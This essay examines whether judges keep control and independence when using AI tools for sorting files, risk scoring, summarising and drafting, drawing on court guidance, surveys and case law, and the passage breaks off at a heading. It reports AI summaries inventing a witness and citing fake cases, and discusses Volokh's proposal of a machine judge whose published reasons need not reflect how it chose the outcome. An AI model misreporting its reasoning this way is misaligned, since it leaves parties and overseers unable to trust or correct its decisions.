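# Can a judge stay in control of a decision that relies on a self-learning system?

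## How judges use learning systems, and what control could mean

Judges in several countries now use software that sorts case files, searches the law, summarises evidence, estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, or drafts rulings. Much of it consists of learning systems, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Nobody can fully inspect how such a system arrives at a given output or predict everything it will produce. When a judge relies on that output, it is unclear how far the judge still controls the decision. This raises a question about judicial independence, which is a judge's freedom to decide under the law alone, without improper influence from inside or outside the judiciary.

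Courts have mostly responded by distinguishing AI that helps judges from AI that replaces them. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the judges of England and Wales commit to adopting AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them. ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* reports that a South African judge, Ingrid Opperman, has distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as a decision-maker or final verifier. Whether a use counts as help or replacement depends partly on the kind of system and partly on the task.

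### Kinds of system

The oldest kind of program follows written rules. For example, a programmer might write a rule that marks an appeal as late if it arrives more than thirty days after the judgment. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the program will do with a given appeal. In a joint paper on AI in the courts, the presidents of Germany's highest regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) point out that people had to program both the knowledge and the rules of early systems of this type by hand, which made the systems laborious to maintain and limited their use.

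With machine learning, developers choose a method and a goal, and the program finds the patterns in examples. To build a system that predicts reoffending, they might give it the records of thousands of released prisoners. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit what those people went on to do. The developers then freeze the numbers and deliver that version to the court. It will give the same file the same score every time, although no person wrote the rule that produces the score.

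Strictly speaking, only systems that keep adjusting themselves after installation are "self-learning". The European Union's legal definition of an AI system allows for such adaptation but does not require it. If the system that predicts reoffending updated itself every month, the same file might score 62% in March and 55% in May, and any tests the court ran before installation would apply to a version the court no longer uses.

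A language model is a learning system that produces text. It learns from enormous quantities of writing to predict the next word or part of a word. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains this to English judges and warns that the most likely wording is not necessarily the most accurate answer. Developers usually keep a language model unchanged after training, as they do with a reoffending predictor. But most language models choose their words partly at random, so identical requests can produce different summaries. They can also produce fluent statements with no basis in any source, known as hallucinations.

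### From sorting files to drafting rulings

Sorting files is the task furthest from the decision. In 2023 the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart had more than 13,000 appeals pending over diesel cars whose makers had allegedly installed software that cut emissions only during official tests. The law firms worked from templates, and the appeal documents often ran past 180 pages. The few facts that distinguished one case from another, such as the engine type or whether the manufacturer had recalled the car, could appear anywhere in them. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes OLGA ("Oberlandesgericht-Assistent", or higher regional court assistant), which the court developed with IBM and launched in 2022.

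For each appeal, OLGA analyses the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply. It extracts the facts the judges specified and assigns the case to a category the judges drew from their own rulings. A judge can see where in the file each fact came from. If the documents give contradictory values, the judge decides the category. The Karlsruhe court also uses OLGA, and according to a paper from the Baden-Württemberg state parliament, the system groups similar cases into virtual stacks that judges can work through together.

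OLGA does more than sort appeals; it also helps prepare decisions. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that owners could claim 5% to 15% of the purchase price even if the maker had not acted intentionally. The project team then extended OLGA to fetch a car's residual value from a commercial database and apply a formula that the judges had set. Suppose an owner paid €30,000, the car is still worth €18,000, and the owner has had €13,000 of use from it. The value and use total €31,000, which is more than the price, so no damage remains. OLGA can then flag the appeal as one that the judges might reject without a hearing, and fill in the template for that decision. OLGA thus uses a trained component to find the facts and a written rule, added by people, to do the calculation.

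Fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 diesel appeals remained in autumn 2025, and Spoenle gives OLGA much of the credit. This is hard to judge from the outside because Spoenle writes as an advocate of the project and reports no error rates, and because the 2023 ruling had itself resolved a central legal question on which many of the appeals depended.

Using AI to search the law brings it a step closer to the decision. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, asks a tool called Learned Hand for the controlling California authorities on a subject. A wrong answer can send a judge to the wrong law, but most legal tools link to the cases they cite, so the judge can open them. Wu also mentions a 2024 Stanford study in which research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to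 33% of queries; both companies say their tools have improved significantly since. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises English judges against using AI to find law they cannot verify independently.

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses an AI tool to summarise cases. He uploads the filings and gets back a timeline and a list of the parties' claims, which used to take a law clerk between half an hour and an hour to prepare. In an age discrimination case, he told Wu, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool for statements that appear discriminatory. A judge can check the statements it finds by turning to the page, but somebody has to read the rest of the evidence to discover any it missed. The English guidance therefore tells judges always to read the underlying documents, even though it lists summarising as a potentially useful task.

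Governments want more of this kind of help. In the Justizministerkonferenz's resolution *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026), the justice ministers of the German states endorsed AI for structuring files and setting the parties' submissions side by side in mass claims. According to Scottish Legal News, the UK government plans to test tools in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. The tools would analyse case material and identify cases ready for trial.

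A risk score is a system's estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The best-known American example is COMPAS, a commercial tool whose scores have reached sentencing judges in Wisconsin. Such a score bears directly on the judge's assessment of how dangerous the person is. The National Center for State Courts, which advises US state courts, therefore places pretrial risk assessment and sentencing recommendations in the second-highest of four risk levels, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The highest level covers automated decisions on matters such as imprisonment, and the Center holds that courts should not use AI for those at all.

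When AI drafts a ruling, it produces the text that the court will issue. Jessner, Rodriguez and a Florida chief judge, Christopher Patterson, told Wu that they let AI write a draft only after they have decided. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, and said that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. The order matters because a judge who has already decided can check the draft against that decision, whereas a draft written before the decision amounts to a proposal.

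Courts disagree about how risky it is to draft with AI. The National Center for State Courts rates the risk "moderate", lower than risk scoring and the same as legal research. Quebec's courts forbid judges to use AI to draft reasons, but let them use it to rephrase or translate what they have written themselves (Lee 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). The courts imposed this rule after a newspaper reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases. In the United States, two federal judges had to correct court documents in 2025 for similar reasons, and attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

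### How many judges use them

The best figures come from the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, including Rodriguez (2026), drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active federal judges, with each of four types of judge represented in proportion. They emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 replies (22.3%).

Of the judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Among the 110 who answered the question about purpose, legal research was the most common use (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Very few reported uses close to the decision: five judges (4.5%) used AI to inform decisions, two (1.8%) to make them, and two (1.8%) to draft documents that the court files in a case.

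These numbers are rough. For a question that splits the judges evenly, the margin of error is 9 points either way, assuming the judges who replied resemble those who did not. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, or users of AI more reluctant to admit it. Only six appeal judges replied. Some answers were also inconsistent. On a later question, 51% of the judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using a listed tool. Some judges did not know what their own clerks were doing. Jaitley and colleagues asked about chatbots and legal research tools, not risk scores, and surveyed only federal judges. Most American judges sit in state courts, where the R Street Institute puts the share of courts using generative AI (language models and similar systems) at 17%.

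One judge passed on a colleague's experience with a summary of a hearing transcript. The summary included a witness who had never testified.

### The release case

The release case, an invented example, combines several of these uses. A judge must decide whether to release a prisoner early. One learning system estimates a 62% risk of reoffending. A language model summarises the 900-page file and drafts a ruling that refuses release. The law lets the judge ignore the output of both systems.

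If the system is accurate on average, about 62 out of a hundred prisoners with a score of 62% will reoffend. The judge can't tell from the score whether this prisoner is among the 62 or the 38, or which entries in the record raised it. How much risk justifies keeping someone in prison is a question for the law and the judge, but the draft answers it by refusing release. The draft gives reasons in the usual form, but they may not reflect what is in the 900 pages.

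Is the judge in control? The word has at least three meanings here.

Control could mean **the legal power to decide**, which the judge has in full. No rule requires the judge to follow the score, the draft has no force until the judge signs it, and the judge is responsible for the ruling. Officials often mean this kind of control when they promise that a human will make the final decision.

A judge has **actual influence on the outcome** if the judge's own assessment makes a difference to it. Suppose the summary leaves out a psychiatrist's report, on page 640 of the file, that is strongly in the prisoner's favour. If the judge would have signed the refusal whatever page 640 contained, the judge's assessment of the prisoner had little effect, and the score and the draft settled the matter. A judge who changes their mind because of a score has not necessarily lost influence, since judges properly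 change their minds because of expert witnesses too. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to stop checking it.

A judge has **a grasp of the grounds** to the extent that he or she can examine each ground on which the decision rests, and accept or reject it. The judge can read the psychiatrist's report, question its author and compare it with other evidence. The judge is much less able to examine the 62% if nobody can tell him or her what produced it.

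A judge can have legal power, influence over the outcome or understanding of the case without having all three. A judge who signs every draft unread keeps the legal power but gives up the influence. Another judge might adopt a policy of refusing release whenever the score exceeds 60%. That policy determines the outcome, but the judge cannot explain why a particular prisoner scored above 60%. On a panel of three, a dissenting judge may understand the case better than the other two and still not affect the result.

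Official statements mix these meanings of control. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the English position statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output. A judge can exercise the legal power to approve an output in a second, but verifying it requires some understanding of what it is based on, so a chronology is far easier to verify than a risk score. The statement also bars AI from determining the outcome of a case, which concerns influence, and from displacing judicial reasoning, which comes closer to the grounds for the decision. The German court presidents are firmer on this last point. They argue in their paper that users must be able to understand, at their own level of knowledge, how a system works and how it produces its results, and that otherwise human control is lost and the system in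 effect acts autonomously.

Whether the judge in the release case is in control depends on what adjudication requires. If it requires only legal power, the judge already has control, however the software works. If it also requires actual influence, the answer depends on what judges do once they have a score and a finished draft. If it requires an understanding of the grounds, the unexplained 62% is a problem even for a careful judge who gives it exactly the weight it deserves.

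## The argument that judicial independence requires control over the reasoning

Lawyers who hold that a judge must be able to examine the grounds of a decision often appeal to judicial independence. Their case runs in five steps:

1. Independence protects how a judge reaches a decision, and not only the judge's freedom from orders.
2. The decision must be the judge's own, so the judge must answer for its grounds.
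3. Nobody can answer for grounds they cannot examine.
4. Nobody can examine the grounds of a learning system's output.
5. So a judge who rests a decision on that output is not independent.

If this argument is right, the judge in the release case gives up independence by refusing release because of the 62%, even though nobody has threatened or bribed the judge. This is surprising because independence usually means protection from other people. Step 4 is a claim about technology and is tested separately later. The other steps concern law and responsibility, and the argument can fail there even if step 4 is true.

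### What independence protects

Article 97 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, makes judges independent and subject only to the law. In an April 2026 paper, the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts argue that this forbids every avoidable influence on how a judge determines the law. They consider an influence avoidable unless the justice system needs it to function. The protection covers the decision itself, but also setting dates, taking evidence, conducting the hearing and writing the decision. Citing a 2010 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice, the presidents add that even instructions about the equipment judges use can interfere with their independence. The protection would therefore extend to a tool that steers a judge towards some pages of a file and away from others, even if the tool never suggested a result.

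The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary are similarly broad. They require judges to decide without "improper influences", direct or indirect, "from any quarter or for any reason" (quoted in Satterthwaite, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*). Margaret Satterthwaite is the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who reports to the UN on threats to courts. The word "improper" permits influences such as evidence and legal argument, so step 1 does not require judges to think alone.

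Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Beaumartin v. France* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found that a national court did not meet this requirement, even though that court had heard the case and pronounced the judgment itself.

Morocco nationalised foreigners' farmland in 1973, including an estate of more than 400 hectares. Under a 1974 treaty, it paid France a lump sum to share out among the French owners. Pierre Beaumartin and his two sisters directly held ten of the 6,000 shares in the company that owned the estate. They also owned almost all of a French company that held another 5,959. A French committee compensated them only for the ten shares they held directly. They went to court, and the case depended on whether the treaty covered people who owned land through a second company.

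The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found the treaty unclear and asked the foreign minister what it meant, a practice dating from 1823. The minister replied that it did not cover such owners. In 1989 the Conseil d'État held that this answer was binding and dismissed the claim.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the family had not had a hearing before an independent tribunal with full jurisdiction. The French judges had taken the answer to the decisive legal question from a member of the government. The family could not challenge that answer and had no say in how the judges worded the question.

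France had argued that the minister was best placed to know what the two states had intended, and had consulted the official who negotiated the treaty. The Strasbourg judges did not find that the minister had misread it, and they declined to speculate about what the Conseil d'État would have decided alone, so a correct interpretation would apparently not have made the procedure acceptable.

*Beaumartin* gives step 1 solid support, but the French judges had to follow the minister in all circumstances, whereas the judge in the release case may ignore the score. In 1990 the Conseil d'État began interpreting treaties itself. It may still ask for the government's opinion, but no longer treats that opinion as binding. The Strasbourg court noted this change without criticising it. So a court may apparently consult even the executive, provided that it then makes up its own mind.

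### Whose decision it is

Article 92 of the Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges". The court presidents infer that human beings must exercise it, and that the judge must make the decision directly and answer for it. They also note that ordinary legislation requires judges to have social competence and to judge to the best of their knowledge and conscience, abilities they believe a machine lacks. Article 101 adds a right to one's lawful judge, and the state would violate that right by letting a system pronounce the ruling.

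The presidents do not object to systems that do clerical work, such as recording a file's metadata. They see a grey area between handling formalities and pronouncing the ruling, where a system helps to prepare the decision. The score, summary and draft in the release case all fall in this area.

What step 2 requires depends on what it means to "answer for" a ground. A minister answers for a department's mistakes without examining every file. If judges had to answer for their rulings only in that way, signing the draft would be enough, and step 3 would be false.

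The presidents ask for more. A judge may adopt a system's suggestion only after checking it and forming a conviction of his or her own, which includes questioning the system's parameters, assessments and results. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, likewise argues that judging cannot consist in confirming an AI system's reasoning. The judge has to reason the case through and set out that reasoning in the judgment. (Whether the written reasons must also be what actually moved the judge is a separate question.)

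On this stricter reading, step 2 requires judges to have their own reason for accepting each ground. *Beaumartin* supports only part of that. The minister's answer was a short statement about what the treaty covered, which the French judges could have compared with the text, but they had given up the power to reject it. In the release case, the judge can reject the score but may have no means of examining it.

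### What it takes to examine a ground

The court presidents come close to stating step 3 outright. With learning systems in mind, they write that anyone who no longer has a sufficient overview of the bases and processes of a decision cannot take responsibility for it.

The presidents are less concerned about programs that follow written rules, and think their use is probably constitutional even if the judge does not understand the technical process. This view is sensible, but it weakens step 3. A judge who uses a program to calculate interest on a debt does not need to be able to read the code, as long as somebody can and the judge could redo the sum by hand.

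Expert evidence raises a similar difficulty. A judge may convict someone partly because of a DNA match without being able to check the chemistry. The judge can still ask the expert how often the method fails and whether the sample could have been contaminated, and can hear a second expert for the defence. Popotas recommends that judges treat AI recommendations the same way, accepting or rejecting them after reasoned analysis.

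Examining a ground can thus mean **tracing** it, by following the steps that produced it, or **testing** it, by comparing it with other evidence or checking how reliable its source has been. Judges routinely rely on grounds that they can test but not trace.

The presidents give an example that fits this distinction. The German word *Bank* can mean a bench or a financial institution. Suppose a language model summarises a case about an assault at a *Bank* in a park. Nobody can see how the model arrived at the meaning "bench". The presidents say that a judge can nevertheless use the summary to prepare a ruling without making the decision opaque. They don't say why, but the obvious explanation is that the judge can check the file.

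So step 3 is plausible if "examine" means "trace or test", but too strict if it means only "trace". Step 4 has to use the word in the same sense. It would be a mistake to argue that judges cannot rely on a learning system because they must be able to test their grounds and nobody can trace the system's output.

In the release case, the judge can test the summary by reading the file, but the 62% risk score is harder to test. A good track record with earlier prisoners would be a reason to trust the score on average. But suppose this prisoner's record includes a failed drug test that the laboratory later withdrew. If a psychiatrist had estimated the risk at 62%, the judge could ask how much the drug test had mattered and what the estimate would be without it. The judge may have no way to find this out about the system's score.

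Satterthwaite calls verification a myth for some systems, partly because a judge cannot easily find out whether flawed or discriminatory data influenced an output. Even where a judge can check the output, repeating the tool's work by hand uses up the time the tool was meant to save. A judge who has to read 900 pages to check a summary of them has little reason to use the summary. A busy court will therefore leave some grounds for an output unexamined, even though it could examine them in principle.

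### From unexamined grounds to lost independence

Suppose that the first four steps are true. Step 5 still does not follow without help.

A judge who decided cases by tossing a coin could not justify any ruling, and an appeal court would overturn them all. But nobody would be influencing the judge. If independence means only freedom from improper influence, this judge would be independent but failing to do the job. The same might be true of a judge who relies on a score without knowing how it was produced.

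The first of two ways to close this gap is to use a wider idea of independence. Article 97 makes judges independent and subject only to the law. The court presidents interpret the second part broadly, as requiring a judge to weigh information in the context of the particular case, consider the social consequences and recognise exceptions. The coin-tosser does none of this, and neither does a judge who follows a score without asking whether this prisoner is an exception. Step 5 follows on this reading, but "not independent" then means little more than "not deciding according to law".

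The other way is to add a premise. Unlike the result of a coin toss, a risk score depends on people's choices. People choose the records from which the system learns, and they decide what counts as reoffending and over how many years. If the judge cannot examine the score, he or she cannot notice or correct the effect of those choices. The judge then decides under the influence of people who should not influence the case. This version makes step 5 a claim about independence in the ordinary sense, but it holds only where someone's choices improperly shape the output.

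The argument must also explain what it means to "rest" a decision on an output. The minister's answer in *Beaumartin* decided the case. If the judge in the release case would have refused release anyway because of a recent assault in prison, the score did no harm. Often the role of an output is less clear. Satterthwaite thinks it is extremely difficult to distinguish tools that only assist judges from tools that can interfere with decisions, because a summary that plays down some evidence may lead a judge to disregard that evidence.

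Satterthwaite nevertheless recommends that predictive analytics never be a basis for prosecution or detention. Taken literally, this would rule out using the 62% figure in the release case, because refusing early release keeps someone in prison. The recommendation does not bind any state, and it does not distinguish between a score that decides the case and one that a judge weighs with other evidence.

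### Four sources of influence

The developer of a risk score might count every new arrest as reoffending. A prisoner from a heavily policed district would then tend to score higher than if only convictions counted. The court presidents hold that private companies must not intrude on the core of judicial power. They allow outsiders to program a system and select its data, as long as the judiciary effectively controls the work. Such control can be hard to arrange. Satterthwaite notes that companies' claims to trade secrets may leave a judiciary without the information it needs to assess errors and bias. Courts also have few suppliers to choose from, so they may find it difficult to leave one.

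The ministry that buys or trains a system may have an interest in how cases are decided. A ministry responsible for prisons, for example, might want to relieve overcrowding or avoid headlines about released prisoners who reoffend. This influence is the closest to that in *Beaumartin*, although here the government acts before any particular case arises and can affect thousands of cases at once. Gioia argues in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and judicial independence* (2024) that independence is not guaranteed if the ministry of justice sets up the system and chooses the past decisions it learns from.

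A pending case from Poland concerns executive-controlled software that assigns cases to judges at random. According to Satterthwaite, a single draw gave one judge 56 cases while others received few or none, and the authorities had not published the source code. A Polish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether such a system is lawful. According to Popotas's summary, the Advocate General, who advises that court, said in a March 2026 opinion that automated allocation without human involvement is acceptable if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. In the Advocate General's view, EU law rules out a power to take cases away from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons. The Advocate General thus treats the discretion of human officials as the more serious problem.

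**The court administration** can press judges to use a system even if nobody has tampered with it. The court presidents think an administration would go too far if it made decision-support software compulsory, nudged judges towards certain results, or left them with no practical alternative. Efficiency targets, staffing formulas or performance reviews could leave judges in that last position. Suppose a court allows three hours for each release decision because judges have a tool that summarises the file. A judge who reads all 900 pages of a file falls behind and may look inefficient at the next review.

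Judges can also be pressured to explain why they departed from an output. Satterthwaite cites a warning from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, that judges may end up writing reasons for not following the system instead of reasons for the decision. In China, Satterthwaite reports, AI tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which encourages judges to conform. Popotas adds that the threat of liability could have a similar effect. Following the score is safer for a judge, because if a prisoner with a high score is released and then commits a serious crime, critics will point first to the score.

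The system's output can influence a judge's decision without anyone intending it. Besides automation bias, the court presidents mention the default effect, the tendency to leave things as they are even when changing them would take little effort. It can affect even judges who distrust the system, because departing from a finished text feels like extra work. In the release case it favours refusal, because the draft is a refusal. The presidents regard a suggestion as an indirect influence on judges if they adopt it automatically, and they want judges free from inner as well as outer pressure to conform. The Basic Principles cover influences from any quarter, which answers the objection that an influence needs somebody to exert it. A prisoner who stays in prison because the judge left the draft unchanged has as much reason to complain as one whose judge was influenced by a person.

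If judges could examine the grounds for an output, they would be better protected against the developer and the ministry. A judge who knew that the score counted arrests could discount it for the prisoner from the heavily policed district. Being able to examine the grounds would do little against pressure from the court administration, which could just as easily impose a simple program that everyone understands. A judge could therefore have full control over the reasoning and still lack independence.

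### Gioia's conditions

Gioia starts with the most favourable case, in which the judiciary collects the data and builds the system itself. Even then, the system must meet three conditions:

- The judiciary must supervise every phase of the system's creation and management. This protects the judiciary as a whole.
- The process must be transparent. This protects individual judges, who can come under pressure from colleagues or from judges with administrative duties.
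- Every judge must be free not to use the system, or to disregard its results.

Gioia also wants judges to use only systems that the law has approved individually and in detail.

Supervision addresses the influence of the developer and the ministry, and the freedom not to use the system addresses the influence of the administration. But that freedom means little if judges who decline to use the system get worse performance reviews. An administration that takes it seriously would have to plan its staffing as if some judges did all the reading themselves. None of the conditions does much to limit the output's influence on the judge. The judge in the release case is free to disregard the draft, but may read it before opening the file.

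Transparency, as Gioia understands it, is the most demanding condition. The judge must be able to explain the algorithm within the decision, and so must understand it completely. Taken strictly, this would prevent a judge from relying on a language model for anything that affects the outcome. The German presidents would allow some such uses, as the park bench example shows. Their position is easier to defend, because the parties only need the judge to have had good reason to accept that the assault happened at a bench, and the judge can find that reason in the file.

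Satterthwaite agrees with Gioia that judges should be in charge. They should decide whether to adopt AI and which tools to use, after consulting technologists, lawyers and the public, and key information about the systems should be publicly available. This leaves open whether each judge should choose individually or the judiciary should choose for everyone. Popotas sees problems with both options. If judges pick their own tools, similar cases may be decided differently because the tools differ, and confidential deliberations may leak. A single official system is easier to check but expensive to build. The administration could also impose it on judges, and any bias in it would affect every court. An official system that judges are free not to use seems the best compromise, and it would fit Gioia's conditions.

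### Information, upbringing and power

Górski (2023) argues in *Why a Human Court?* that a decision can rely on data and still be independent, because independence means that nobody interferes with the decision-making. Górski is defending the possibility of courts in which an algorithm gives the judgment, so the point should apply even more strongly to a human judge who merely consults one.

This is a good objection to step 5 as it stands. Receiving information, such as a risk score, is part of a judge's job, but information can become interference. In *Beaumartin*, the French government defended the minister's role partly by arguing that the minister knew things the judges did not. The problem was that the judges had to accept the minister's answer and the family could not contest it. A risk score starts to resemble that answer if the government shapes it, the prisoner cannot challenge it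 and judges routinely follow it. Górski accepts that software can be used to influence judges unduly, but regards this as the same problem as any other undue influence on judges and would address it with technical safeguards.

Second, Górski argues that human judges are "programmed" too, by their knowledge of the law, the databases they search, their background and their prejudices. People with enough expertise can check the data behind an algorithm, but nobody can look inside a judge's mind.

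The comparison is fair up to a point. No judge could fully explain how twenty years of practice affect his or her view of a prisoner. However, legal education does not supply an estimate for a particular prisoner, and a judge who finds a precedent unconvincing can read its reasoning and distinguish the case. Judges also differ, so an appeal court may correct the result when one judge is unusually harsh. If both courts consult the same score, they may share its mistakes.

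The claim that anyone can check the data is also too optimistic. The algorithm behind the American risk tool COMPAS is a trade secret, as Winter (2022) points out in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*.

Winter also cites evidence that supports an objection based on accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a system on the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. The system predicted who would miss a court date or be arrested again better than the judges did. In simulations, using it could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by 18.5% to 41.9% without any increase in missed court dates and new arrests. If the five-step argument required judges to ignore such a system, many people would be jailed to protect judicial independence, even though that independence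 exists for their benefit.

Accuracy alone does not answer the argument, because *Beaumartin* suggests that a court can lose its independence to a source that is right. But the source in *Beaumartin* was a minister whose answer the court had to follow. If judges had commissioned and tested the New York system themselves, and remained free to depart from it, relying on it would be much more like relying on a well-tested forensic method, and it is hard to see who would be improperly influencing them.

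Winter believes a shift of power towards advanced AI is the greater long-term danger to independence. Systems that match or surpass humans at everything relevant to judging could replace most judges. Courts run by such systems would have less democratic legitimacy than courts run by people, and legislatures could use this as a reason to write ever more specific rules that leave the courts little discretion. Voters who disliked a ruling would blame the legislature for the law or for choosing the system, so even politicians who valued independent courts would come under pressure to control them more closely. Power would then move from the judiciary to the legislature, which Winter presents as a risk rather than a forecast.

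Controlling the reasoning in individual cases would not prevent such a shift. A judge could understand the grounds for every decision and still have almost nothing left to decide. In Winter's scenario, AI replaces judges, but power can also shift while judges remain in place. A government that wants fewer prisoners to get early release would ordinarily have to change the law, which means a public debate and a vote. If it controlled a risk score that most judges followed, it could instead have the developer count more incidents as reoffending. Scores would rise and releases would fall, even though each judge would still be free to ignore the score.

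## Whether a judge's written reasons must be what produced the decision

Imagine that the judge in the release case refuses release and signs a ruling that gives three reasons: the prisoner assaulted someone last month, has not finished a treatment programme, and has nowhere suitable to live. All three are true, and together they legally justify the refusal. But the judge had made the decision upon seeing the 62%, which the ruling does not mention.

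**Operative reasons** are the considerations that led the judge to the decision, in this example the score. **Justifying reasons** are the considerations that support the decision in law, whether or not they influenced the judge. Here they are the assault, the unfinished programme and the housing. Ideally, the two are the same.

If judges only owe reasons that justify the decision, a language model can write them, and the judge takes responsibility for them by checking that they are true and sufficient. If judges owe the reasons that actually produced the decision, they must also know what influenced them. That is harder when they may have been swayed by an unexplained number or simply by having a finished draft in front of them.

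### What the duty to give reasons is for

Judges have to give reasons for most of their important decisions. This duty serves the losing party, the appeal court, the public and the judge, but not all of these groups need the written reasons to be the ones that produced the decision.

The losing party often needs the written reasons to be what produced the decision. Suppose a judge refuses a prisoner's application, citing an unfinished treatment programme and a lack of housing. The prisoner finishes the programme, finds a flat and applies again a year later. The new application is stronger if those shortcomings led to the refusal. But if the judge relied on the system's score, and neither change affects it, the prisoner will probably get the same answer, having worked for a year on the wrong problem.

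An appeal court that decides a legal question afresh needs only the justifying reasons, because it checks only whether they are correct and sufficient. On facts and matters of discretion, appeal courts usually give the first judge more leeway, because that judge heard the witnesses and weighed the evidence. This leeway makes sense only if the judge did weigh the evidence. An appeal court also cannot correct a judge who acted on a forbidden ground, such as the prisoner's religion, and left it out of the ruling.

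Reasons that justify a decision meet many of the public's needs even if they did not produce it. Lawyers, for example, read them to find out which arguments will count in the next case. But people also care who is deciding. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, commented on a district judge who had told the Wall Street Journal how he used AI in an election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026), the court quoted a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not perceive that federal judges outsource that judgment. A judge could prevent that perception by keeping quiet about using AI, but this would make scrutiny harder. If a score settled most release cases while the rulings discussed assaults and housing,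 citizens who read the rulings would not learn that they ought to be debating the score.

Writing reasons also disciplines the judge. A judge who intends to refuse release may discover, while trying to explain why, that the prison has withdrawn the assault charge and that little else supports refusing. American lawyers say such a ruling "won't write". This discipline can work even if the judge started from a hunch, as long as he or she would give up the outcome if the reasons did not support it.

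### The output view

On the output view, written reasons only need to persuade, and their origin is irrelevant. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) defends this view with a thought experiment about AI systems that might one day replace judges altogether.

Volokh proposes a competition in which an AI system and, say, ten average human judges write rulings in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the rulings without knowing who wrote them. If the system's rulings persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's, Volokh would in principle accept the system as a judge. The system would have to explain its rulings, because the public would not trust a machine that gave no explanation.

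Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness as the test of a ruling because experts disagree about what is correct, and a single expert may find several answers defensible. Each expert can still say whether a ruling convinced them that its result was right.

To decide a case, the system would write the most persuasive ruling it could for each possible outcome, then choose the outcome whose ruling it rated most persuasive. Suppose that, in the release case, it estimates that its best ruling refusing release would convince 70 out of 100 experts and its best one granting it would convince 55. The system would then refuse release.

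The published reasons would concern the assault, the treatment programme and the housing, but the refusal came from comparing 70 with 55, which the ruling would not mention. Volokh openly accepts this. He thinks the system should offer reasons that support its result, not a true account of how it got there. He compares two imaginary machine judges. Hal applies programmed legal rules, whereas Robby generates millions of possible rulings and screens them against precedents. If Robby's rulings persuade more often, Volokh would prefer Robby, even though its method looks nothing like legal reasoning.

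Volokh limits the persuasion test to the law and its application to the facts. For findings of fact, he suggests a different test, based on recorded testimony in which some witnesses lie and others are mistaken. How likely the prisoner is to reoffend is a factual question, so even under Volokh's approach somebody would have to show that the 62% estimate was accurate, however well written the ruling was.

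A ruling can also persuade because of what its author left out. Someone who reads the refusal without knowing about the psychiatrist's report on page 640 has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Volokh's panel would be partly protected because it would read rival rulings in the same case, and one of the human judges might have discussed the report. A judge who receives a single draft has no other ruling to compare it with.

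### Human judges as black boxes

Volokh's best support for the output view is a comparison with human judges, who often cannot say with confidence why they believed one witness over another or exercised their discretion as they did. They have a reaction, produced by what Volokh calls the real neural nets in their brains, then offer an explanation they hope will persuade. Most decline to discuss their past decisions outside court, so a judge can easily get away with giving insincere reasons.

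The legal realists, a school of American lawyers prominent in the 1920s and 1930s, had similar doubts. Many of them thought that legal rules allow more than one defensible answer, and that judges often choose a result first and find the rule afterwards. Volokh cites Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, who reported in 2015 that judges' feelings about litigants often influence their decisions, even in ways the law does not allow.

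Pennsylvania's rules require a trial judge to write an opinion only after someone appeals, and many judges end theirs by telling the appeal court that it should affirm their order. Volokh mentions this to show that judges write to persuade. It also shows that a legal system can function when judges write their reasons after the decision, with an interest in defending it.

All this suggests that written reasons are often incomplete, but not that they have no effect. A judge may feel sorry for a prisoner and still refuse release because the statute leaves no choice. And judges can owe sincerity even though nobody can check it, just as witnesses must tell the truth even though liars are hard to catch.

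Volokh still gives some weight to the reasons that actually produce a decision. He condemns a judge who picks the result most likely to please the voters, even though that judge's ruling might persuade everyone who reads it. He replies that a machine would have no career to advance. But the people who decide whom it should persuade, and how to measure success, may have interests of their own.

The comparison is also harder to apply to a judge who uses AI, because Volokh compares a human black box with a mechanical one that would replace it. In the release case, the two operate one after the other. The judge's hunches and sympathies all remain, and the score and the draft add influences that the judge cannot trace.

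### Justification as a limit on the outcome

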